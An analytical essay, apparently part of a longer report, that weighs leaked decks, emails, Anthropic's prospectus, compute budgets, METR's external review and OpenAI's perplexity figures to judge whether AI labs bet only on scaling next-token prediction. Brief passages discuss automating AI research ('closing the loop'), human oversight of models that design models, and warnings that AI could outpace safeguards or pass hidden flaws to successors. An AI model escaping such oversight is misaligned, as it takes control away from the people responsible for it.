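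The deck's numbers show how little of a plan a leak can contain. A common rule of thumb for the operations in a pretraining run is

C ≈ 6ND

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as in the scaling law. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 scaling work suggested, 10^25 operations would train a model of roughly 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. TechCrunch called this several orders of magnitude more than the biggest models of the time. In fact it was about 30 times the figure for GPT-3 and only four times the figure for Google's PaLM, which came out in 2022.

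The run would also have cost about $45 million, less than a twentieth of the planned billion dollars. Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip at the time, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the run would take about 22 million chip-hours, or less than seven weeks on 20,000 chips. This estimate assumes that each chip costs $2 an hour.

The rest may have been for experiments, failed runs, later training stages, salaries or serving customers. TechCrunch's report doesn't give the split. In AIwire's slightly different wording, the model itself would cost a billion dollars to develop. A reader of that version could easily conclude that Anthropic was relying entirely on one enormous pretraining run, which would look a lot like scaling up next-token prediction alone.

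This is the risk of treating a leak as the whole plan. Companies fill a deck with the parts of their plan that help raise money, and reporters then pick out what is newsworthy. Plans also change. Anthropic never released a model called Claude-Next, and its first model with a separate reasoning mode came out in February 2025, four months after the 18 months ended.

### OpenAI's emails and its internal bets

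OpenAI's private record goes back further, and its early documents emphasize approaches other than language models. In June 2017, a year before GPT-1, Ilya Sutskever sent Musk a progress update that later became public through the lawsuit. One section described self-play as a key path to AGI. In self-play, an AI system learns by competing against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is. The update covered the video game Dota, robotics and simulated wrestlers.

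OpenAI said much the same in public that October, writing in a blog post about its simulated wrestlers that it was increasingly confident self-play would be a core part of powerful AI systems. The public and private texts, four months apart, show about the same enthusiasm for self-play, and the phrase "a key path" leaves room for other methods.

Another email to Musk, from July 2017, comes closer to a theory of scaling. The sender argued that the neural network, the oldest and simplest idea in AI, had been right all along and had needed modern hardware to work. The sender added that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI on computers that were too slow, just as physicists can't make certain discoveries with too small a particle accelerator. This analogy implies that computing power is necessary for AGI, but not that it is sufficient, since physicists with a large accelerator still have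 to do the physics.

In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk by email that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. This is the best reason in this collection to distrust OpenAI's public texts. OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 to answer Musk's accusations. It shows that OpenAI's leaders were prepared to withhold research and saw publication partly as a way to attract recruits, but they weren't planning to publish a false account of their methods.

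By 2019 OpenAI was withholding information relevant to whether existing techniques are enough to reach AGI, according to a profile by the journalist Karen Hao in MIT Technology Review in February 2020, based on nearly three dozen interviews. Hao described two theories of how to reach AGI. The first is that all the necessary techniques already exist and only need to be scaled up and assembled. The second is that deep learning won't be enough and the field needs a new paradigm. Hao placed OpenAI almost entirely in the first camp, though Greg Brockman and Sutskever denied that this was their only strategy.

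Her main evidence was the work of a team called Foresight, which tested how far OpenAI could push existing algorithms with more data and computing power. OpenAI kept the results secret for about six months because it saw them as its main competitive advantage, then published the first scaling laws in January 2020. During those six months, OpenAI believed in scale more strongly than it let on.

But the same profile also contains evidence that OpenAI did not see language models as the only route to AGI. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, described its projects to Hao as a portfolio of bets. The language team was betting that a system could learn a great deal about the world from language alone, while the robotics team was testing the opposite theory, that intelligence needs a body. The company wanted to test every bet before discarding it, and expected the teams to eventually merge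 into a single technical direction. Hao also reported on a secret project to train one system on images, text and other data with a huge amount of computing power. According to people who knew the plan, the leadership considered this the most promising way to reach AGI.

Calling an approach "most promising" ranks it above others, which supports an entry of "asserted" for the chosen bet in the multimodal column. If Hao read the leadership correctly, "scale and assemble" supports an entry of "thought likely" for sufficiency. OpenAI did narrow its portfolio when it closed its robotics team in 2021, and Brockman gave a similar reason for closing Sora five years later.

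### Anthropic's prospectus

To sell shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June, in a notice limited by rule to a few basic facts, that it had submitted a confidential draft. It filed publicly on 26 October and amended the filing a week later. The company priced its shares at $83, according to *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026), and trading began on 19 November.

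AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish every earlier confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Readers can then compare successive versions in EDGAR, the SEC's public database, and see what the company added, softened or removed.

The length of a filing's risk section is easy to compare but is weak evidence of what a lab believes about the route to AGI. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main body of a September draft. The public version had 93 pages out of 335, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used about 38 of 277 pages in its prospectus, about half Anthropic's share. But SpaceX also launches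 rockets and sells satellite internet, and most of the risks in those businesses have nothing to do with how anyone trains a language model, so the smaller share doesn't suggest that xAI's leaders are surer of their method. Musk's remark that Grok 5 had a 10% chance of reaching AGI is better evidence of xAI's view.

The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that the prospectus's definition of "Powerful AI" lists much the same abilities as Amodei's essays. Those abilities don't commit Anthropic to any architecture, so Amodei's remark that such a system would probably resemble today's language models is better evidence of how he expects it to be built.

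The prospectus is more revealing about research automation. Zvi Mowshowitz went through it closely on his Substack, thezvi, and concluded that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. This is his paraphrase and may be sharper than the original wording, but Anthropic had already discussed the idea publicly. Its June article on AI that builds itself included a timeline whose last stage, dated "20XX?", was also called "Closing the loop", and said that agents could become capable enough to build and train models. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic told investors in October that its business couldn't do without something it had presented to the public in June as a possibility with no date.

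Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November went further, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report that translates the new risk factor at length. Anthropic added that it had previously been slow to notice a large speedup in its research. It also added that it might soon reach the threshold for dramatic AI-driven progress set in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It based this on internal measurements and expectations for its next generation of models, and said that no existing model had reached the threshold.

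The report's summary is less precise than the passage the report translates. According to the summary, staff failed to notice jumps in the models' abilities, but Anthropic wrote that it had missed an increase in the speed of research. According to the headline, recursive self-improvement is close, but Anthropic wrote only that it "might soon" reach a threshold it had defined itself.

The admission about the past is the strongest evidence among these statements, because it is factual, embarrasses the company, and could lead to a lawsuit if false. The "might soon" forecast is much weaker. 凤凰网 notes that sceptics see a prospectus as partly promotional, and self-improving AI excites some investors as well as alarming others. But the forecast does fit what Amodei had written publicly in mid-2026, that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two.

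Anthropic added that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. The plan is therefore to automate model development under human supervision, although a company that needs this automation to beat its rivals will be under pressure to supervise lightly.

All this strengthens Anthropic's entry for research automation and leaves the exclusivity row blank.

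### If progress stops

The risks that reporters picked out of the prospectus are mostly about AI progressing too fast. Boston 25 News quotes a warning that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News reports another warning, that models might pass flaws to their successors in ways that are hard to detect or repair.

The opposite risk, that language models stop improving, matters more to whether Anthropic is betting on them, and the filing's commercial details show how exposed the company is. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic also warns that the differences between leading models may narrow. If language models stopped improving, customers would have less reason to pay for Anthropic's newest one, and cheaper rivals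 would catch up. Anthropic would still owe the at least $417 billion it has committed to renting chips and servers.

These figures show very clearly which bet Anthropic has chosen, and the contracts already signed add to its ordinary business reasons for that bet.

Anthropic's prospectus also qualifies Amodei's September essay, though on the pace of AI development, not the method. Amodei called in the essay for the industry to slow down. Wang and Soni point out that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later, and that in the prospectus it describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. The two texts are consistent if Anthropic will slow down only when its competitors do, which is how Mowshowitz reads the filing.

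Readers of the prospectus disagree about its tone. Wang and Soni write that few companies, if any, have warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. They differ because the filing is startling compared with an ordinary prospectus but subdued compared with Anthropic's essays, which is roughly what one would expect given the incentives.

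### What regulators can see

The most useful document for this question may be a standard form that the public will never read. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fill in the form for each model. They describe the main stages of training, the methods they used, what they designed the model to optimise, and how and why they made the key design choices. They also record the kinds of data, the computing power and the energy used. Comparing these forms across three generations of a lab's models could show how the balance between pretraining and later stages had shifted, and what reasons the lab gave.

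OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation from all of them. Companies hand over the more sensitive parts only when the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks, and officials must by law keep them confidential. A company that supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public gets a summary of the training data, which can show that a model learned from video as well as text, but not how much reinforcement learning followed.

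Even a leaked set of complete forms would leave gaps, because the form covers how a company built an existing model but not what the company is researching for five years from now or whether its leaders think a world model could reach AGI. Outside reviewers with special access, such as METR at Anthropic, look at risk rather than beliefs about rival methods.

### How much silence counts

None of the private texts above includes a claim that every other method will fail. Their silence about rival methods has ordinary explanations, though someone who already suspects the labs may take it as a sign that they hide the belief well. A deck is written to sell one product, securities lawyers cut unnecessary remarks, and forms collect only the information they require.

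How much a silent document should count depends on how likely it was to reveal the belief if the belief existed. Let p be the probability, before reading, that a lab's leaders privately think only language models can work, and let r be the chance that the document would show it if they did. If the document contains nothing of the kind, the new probability is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab secretly believes language models alone are the only route to AGI. If it does, a candid technical email to a co-founder might have a 30% chance of revealing the belief, so an email that doesn't mention it lowers the probability to about 15%. Five such emails would lower it to about 4% if they were independent, though emails between the same few people rarely are. A prospectus might have only a 2% chance of revealing the belief, so one that doesn't mention it lowers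 the probability only from 20% to 19.7%. In this calculation, leaving the belief out of a document never makes it more likely that the lab holds it, though the omission can be almost worthless as evidence.

If Anthropic had warned in an early draft of its filing that some other kind of AI might overtake language models, and then deleted the warning, readers would have good reason to ask why. The reason might be routine, since the SEC comments on drafts and lawyers often rewrite them in response. The SEC normally publishes its comments and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means around mid-December 2026.

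## Checking where a lab puts its computing power and effort

How a lab uses its chips and staff can show priorities that its documents leave out. It is also a useful check on what the lab says, because running a huge reinforcement learning programme just for show would be very expensive. But labs publish little about how they divide their computing power, so most public figures are outside estimates with wide margins of error.

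Almost any budget can seem to confirm a theory after the fact, so it is best to decide beforehand how a lab would divide its resources under each strategy. A lab might be pursuing next-token scaling alone, language models combined with other methods such as RL and tools, or several routes at once.

| Observation | Bare next-token scaling | Language models plus other methods | Several routes |
|---|---|---|---|
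| Computing power | Nearly all for pretraining and the experiments that prepare for it; about 1% or less for RL | A large or growing share for RL; many experiments on RL, tools and memory | Separate large runs for systems that aren't language models |
| Kinds of data | More and more text, perhaps with images and sound | The same, plus graded tasks and practice environments | Also robot data, self-play or video with actions, for separate models |
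| Research lines | Other lines close, and stay closed when chips become plentiful | Lines that improve the main model survive | Lines survive even if they neither improve the main model nor earn money |
| Hiring and acquisitions | Pretraining engineers and owners of text | RL researchers, suppliers of graded tasks, toolmakers | Also robotics and world-model teams with their own budgets |
| Released models | Base models with light tuning for manners | Reasoning models with tools and memory | More than one kind of general system |

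Some of these observations are much more informative than others. Devoting a lot of computing power to experiments, for example, is ambiguous evidence, because a lab that relied on pretraining would still have to train many small models to fit its scaling curves and choose its data. It counts against the bare bet only if the experiments are about something else.

The contents of released models are the easiest evidence to check, and they most clearly distinguish a lab that relies on language models alone from labs that take other approaches. It is harder to distinguish a lab that adds methods to its language models from one that pursues several routes to AGI. For example, Hassabis plans to merge a world model into Google DeepMind's language model, which would fit either description.

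### Final training runs and everything else

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development and another $1.8 billion on running finished models. About a tenth of the R&D money went into final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

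The largest of those final runs produced GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that it used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives a cost of about $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives about $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, contrary to the popular belief that a lab spends nearly all of its compute budget on one very large run.

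The totals are uncertain, partly because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included a forecast for the last quarter of that year. The documents also spread part of the research cost over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If the period were four years, the R&D total would be about $7 billion and the share for final runs would fall to about 7%.

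Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had to disclose their R&D compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with the estimated cost of the models each company released, allowing for a one-quarter delay between spending and release.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
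|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs took less than half of the money at all three companies, even though OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times either of the others. MiniMax's share may have been higher because a company behind the frontier can copy what already works and skip many experiments, rather than because it has more faith in scaling. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's report that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit the copying explanation well, and three companies are too few to test it.

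MiniMax also shows how customer demand can make this kind of evidence harder to interpret. Its video generator, Hailuo 02, took about 40% of its estimated training compute for 2025. A lab pursuing several routes to AGI would be expected to do a separate large training run for a video model. But Hailuo also brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, so the company may have been investing in a product that sold well.

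These shares don't separate pretraining from RL, because Denain and Wu count both as part of the final run. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI had to assume that the extra training used between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute, so it could have been anything from a minor addition to a major part of the work.

The unit of measurement matters too. Denain and Wu convert arithmetic operations into money like this:

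cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A lab that spends equal amounts of money on RL and pretraining may be doing far fewer operations for RL. RL uses the chips less efficiently because the model has to generate many attempts before it can learn from them. Suppose a run takes 10^24 operations on chips that cost $2 an hour each and have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips actually reach. Pretraining at 25% utilisation would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost $2.2 million. The same number of operations for RL at 10% utilisation would cost $5.6 million.

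### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Under the bare bet, each new flagship model should take more pretraining than the last. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training very likely used less compute in total, although OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion to about $9 billion that year.

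Until around September 2024, developers of most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. New techniques for training reasoning models then let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. Epoch AI gives an illustrative example in which $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training replace $200 million and $2 million. GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than $500 million, according to a footnote in the same article.

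OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because it lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at programming. A smaller model is also cheaper to run. OpenAI could have chosen one for these practical reasons without anyone there losing faith in pretraining.

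They also suggested that the pattern wouldn't last. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, labs could increase the compute for this later training tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute and pretraining stays the same size, it catches up after eight months. Another tenfold increase would then take several times the previous total compute, so labs could no longer get gains by adding relatively little. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI later pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, which fits the forecast, though calculating the total compute would also require knowing how long the run lasted.

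Judging by GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra together, OpenAI seems to put its resources wherever the next improvement takes the fewest. A critic who looked only at GPT-5 might have concluded that the company was giving up on larger pretraining runs, or, from GPT-6 Astra alone, that it was relying on them again.

Looking only at released models can also miss large pretraining runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, discusses Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic had promised but not released. Bloomberg had reported that it was delayed, in a wider story about disappointing results from large runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis said instead that Anthropic had finished the model, found that it performed well, and used it to generate training data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The older Opus cost customers $75 per million tokens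 of output, compared with $15 for Sonnet, so Anthropic had little reason to sell the large model if it could transfer most of the ability to the small one. If SemiAnalysis was right, an estimate of Sonnet's own training compute would miss much of the pretraining behind it.

### What DeepSeek and xAI disclosed about RL

DeepSeek has published more useful numbers than any American lab. Its December 2024 report on V3 listed about 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining and only 5,000, or about 0.2% as much, for everything after the base model was complete. A September 2025 paper in *Nature* listed 147,000 chip-hours in total for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, and an experimental version called R1-Zero. That is about 5.5% of V3's pretraining total. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that V3.2's later training used more than 10% as much computing power as its pretraining.

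The share therefore rose about fiftyfold in a year, though pretraining still cost much more. Some headlines gave the cost of R1 as $294,000, which is the price of the 147,000 hours at $2 each. That figure excludes the base model, which DeepSeek had priced at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had added RL on top of pretraining, but someone reading those headlines could easily think that RL had replaced it.

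xAI claimed a much higher share. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run RL at the scale of pretraining, and it showed a chart in which the two took about the same amount of compute. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If the company split that equally, it spent about $250 million on RL, roughly 850 times the figure for R1. But this was a product launch, and xAI didn't publish the chip-hours behind the chart.

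DeepSeek's 10% and xAI's roughly 50% don't fit a strategy of scaling next-token prediction alone. But both companies were training language models, so the figures aren't evidence of a separate route to AGI.

The figures also don't mean that the two companies had a new theory of intelligence. In a separate analysis of benchmark results since 2023, Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models, after an initial jump. Heavier use of RL was one of several changes made within a few months of each other, so it can't be credited with all of the improvement. Still, a lab that saw results like these would have put more money into RL whatever it believed about the limits of text prediction.

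### Data, acquisitions and research lines

Spending on data has moved in the same direction. For V3.2, DeepSeek built more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts to train the model as an agent. These are used to score the model's attempts at tasks, so a lab relying only on pretraining would have little use for them. Epoch AI said a shortage of good reinforcement learning environments was one of the things that might hold back later GPT models.

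Acquisitions are harder to interpret because companies buy other companies for many reasons. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. An advert for Scale that ran with Patel's May 2025 podcast episode *How Does Claude 4 Think?* offered high-quality data to "fuel post-training". The purchase fits a plan to build language models with a lot of post-training, but it also brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's new lab, and hiring him may have been the main reason for the deal. Anthropic's purchase of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript, in December 2025 is easier to interpret. Bun helps Claude Code, so the purchase is an investment in the software around the model.

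Hiring for a separate approach would be stronger evidence that a lab is pursuing several routes. xAI, for example, recruited world-model researchers from Nvidia. Among the large labs, Google DeepMind is the clearest example of research beyond language models, with work ranging from Genie to AlphaFold. OpenAI's closure of Sora suggests a narrower focus, but the company kept some of the research for robotics.

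### METR's review inside Anthropic

Staff at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, have seen more of a frontier lab's internal figures than any other outsiders. From 12 August to 29 October, they studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

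Much of what Anthropic showed METR would help determine which bet Anthropic is making. thezvi quotes the list, which includes historical data on pretraining and RL, the training compute in each domain, and how much progress Anthropic attributed to particular staff. METR also saw internal surveys and test scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed about 15 people. It didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic held back a few things it considered too sensitive.

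METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say only that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

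METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The result would have helped readers judge Anthropic's commitment to safety, but it matters less here because it wouldn't have shown whether the capabilities compute went entirely to pretraining or was spread over ten methods.

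METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The measured figure is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

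The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident the speed-up was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". METR had expected little acceleration, because progress had depended heavily on adding compute and each addition tended to bring a smaller return. If Anthropic could improve its models only by enlarging its training runs, faster progress would have required those runs to grow faster.

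METR was explaining why progress sped up, so compute may still be responsible for a good deal of the progress itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, 6 from growing compute and 4 from better methods. If they now gain 19 points a year and growing compute still adds 6, better methods account for the other 13. Compute then explains none of the acceleration but still almost a third of the progress.

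"Better methods" could also mean better ways of doing pretraining. A lab devoted to next-token prediction might find cleaner data or a more efficient network and make faster progress without using more chips. The estimates of algorithmic progress might have shown where the gains came from, but Anthropic redacted them. METR's finding therefore counts against a crude version of the bare bet, in which only size matters, but much less against a version in which the lab keeps finding better ways to predict the next token. The list of data that METR saw may be better evidence, because it shows that Anthropic tracks RL separately from pretraining, with its own measures of progress, which would be strange if RL were only a minor final step.

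The review has more on research automation. METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting people, and that other causes played a larger role in late 2025. In February, Amodei had estimated the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on the report, Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Three days earlier, the company had told investors that no existing model had reached that threshold.

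Anthropic has since taken a step towards publishing such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, including how a lab allocates its compute, and includes a snapshot from inside the company. Such a measure could distinguish between the bets only if it separated pretraining, RL and work on other kinds of model, and if several labs reported it in the same units.

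### Combining the evidence with invented numbers

Bayes' rule can combine observations that point in different directions. One starts with the odds that a lab has made the bare bet, then multiplies them, for each observation, by how many times as likely that observation is if the lab has made the bet as if it hasn't. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose the odds that the lab is making the bare bet start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The lab then closes a video model. The chance of that is 0.6 if it is making the bet and 0.3 if it isn't, so the odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. On this calculation alone, the closure would seem to give the critics a good deal of support.

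But every model the lab releases has also been through an RL stage. The chance of that is 0.05 under the bare bet and 0.95 otherwise. Putting both observations together gives

(1/9) × (0.6/0.3) × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.0117

These are odds of about 1 to 86, a probability of about 1.2%. The RL stage is stronger evidence than the closure because companies close products for many reasons, but a lab that expects nothing from RL has little reason to pay for it every time.

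The 0.05 is the most debatable number in the calculation. A lab might expect AGI from pretraining alone and still use a little RL to make its chatbot polite enough for customers. If the RL stage were that small, 0.5 would be a fairer figure, and the result would be about 10.5%, roughly where the calculation began. The estimate therefore depends on whether later training uses 0.2% as much compute as pretraining, as for DeepSeek's V3, or about the same amount, as xAI claimed for Grok 4. The calculation also assumes that the two observations are independent given the lab's bet, but they may not be, since a lab could close a video model to free chips for RL.

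The remaining 98.8% covers all other labs, including those that work only on language models with RL and those that pursue several routes. The RL stage does little to distinguish between them, and the closure points slightly toward labs that concentrate on language models.

### Why a budget is weak evidence of belief

Even perfect accounts would show only which approaches a lab has funded, not whether its leaders think the others would fail. When chips are scarce, a lab may have to pick one approach even if its leaders think several would work.

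Labs are short of computing power, though some more than others. Epoch AI estimates that even OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI then committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. It still closed Sora that spring. Brockman's explanation that OpenAI didn't have enough computing power could still be true, because demand for its other models was growing as well. SpaceX, which owns xAI, can less easily blame a shortage, because it rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. But the rent pays for other things, and renting out chips doesn't prove that a company has run out of ideas it believes in.

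Changes in a lab's spending over time are more informative than any one year's budget. If chips became plentiful and a lab still refused to restart cheap research on other methods, that would be some evidence that it thought those methods were hopeless. Spending on such research could look tiny in a large lab's accounts and still be substantial in dollars. One per cent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute for 2025 would be about $90 million, nearly two-thirds of what MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in a year.

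## Reading the perplexity figures that labs have published

A lab's budget shows how much it spends on each stage of training, but not which stage it credits with a model's intelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the company's view on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, alongside measurements of OpenAI's own models. Readers can therefore check his view against some of the data he bases it on.

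### Where Pachocki thinks the intelligence comes from

In the essay, which OpenAI published, Pachocki writes that modern AI may look like older software, with many techniques that each target a particular ability. He thinks most of those techniques are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor on a very large body of data.

Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent here, because better predictions make a smaller file. A program that gives a token probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1% takes nearly seven.

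He argues that RL and prompting "elicit" what the base model can already do. That is a claim about where intelligence comes from, and it isn't among the five claims in the grid, so his essay fills fewer cells than its confident tone suggests.

| Claim | Pachocki, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Blank, though he leans towards it for a model in a harness |
| Exclusivity | Blank |
| Necessity | Blank |
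| Chosen bet | Asserted, for a model after RL |
| Research automation | Thought possible, for a model after RL |

He expects more "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be, so he can't promise that they will include everything AGI needs. He calls progress on compression the main way that surprising new abilities emerge, which leaves room for other ways. It is clearer that OpenAI has bet on this approach, because he says the company has long used log-perplexity as its primary measure of progress on what he calls the "intelligence substrate".

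He thinks that AI could conceivably automate research and bring about a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Those advances would give OpenAI a better predictor, but he doesn't discuss whether they would also supply something that prediction lacks.

Someone could agree with Pachocki about the source of GPT-6's abilities and still expect the useful data for prediction to run out before AGI. They could also think that a program like AlphaZero, which needed no human examples, would reach AGI by another route. His "compressor" doesn't have to be a language model, since a world model that predicts video also compresses it.

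The essay is more relevant to the charge that a lab is only scaling next-token prediction. Heavy spending on RL is normally evidence against that charge, but it is much weaker evidence if the lab thinks RL only brings out what next-token prediction has already created. Critics who say that OpenAI sees everything as fundamentally next-token prediction are therefore closer to Pachocki's view than OpenAI's RL budget would suggest.

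### From log-perplexity to perplexity

Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives more exact values from OpenAI's chart for the newest models.

The figures appear to be natural logarithms, the usual convention in training software, so raising e to each one gives the perplexity. The last column of the table shows e raised to the negative of each figure, which is the probability the model typically assigned to the correct token (the geometric mean).

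| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model exactly at 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 45% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

If the logarithms were in base 2, the first three perplexities would be 1.99, 1.88 and 1.74, but the order of the models would stay the same.

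The increase from 37% to 47% over four years compounds with each token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra multiplies the probability of the whole passage by e^22.9, or about nine billion. Used for compression, Astra could store the same code in about 23% fewer bits than GPT-3.5. Neither figure measures how much more intelligent Astra is.

Pachocki connects the two by recalling what each model could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. He describes watching the solutions arrive one after another in a Slack thread.

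Zvi Mowshowitz, writing at thezvi, accepts this account but questions whether the lower loss caused the results. Almost everything else at OpenAI improved over the same period as loss and mathematical ability, so the order of events can't show causation. The successful model had presumably also been through RL, like OpenAI's other recent models.

The figures are even harder to interpret because the floor of the loss, the lowest value any model could reach, is unknown. If perfect prediction of OpenAI's code still left a loss of 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable loss. If the floor were 0.2, the same improvement would remove only about a fifth. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right, but this expectation means that either a fast or a slow fall in the loss could count as support for his theory.

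### The flat years and the fall

The decline in log-perplexity on the chart steepens after February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 takes about four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second.

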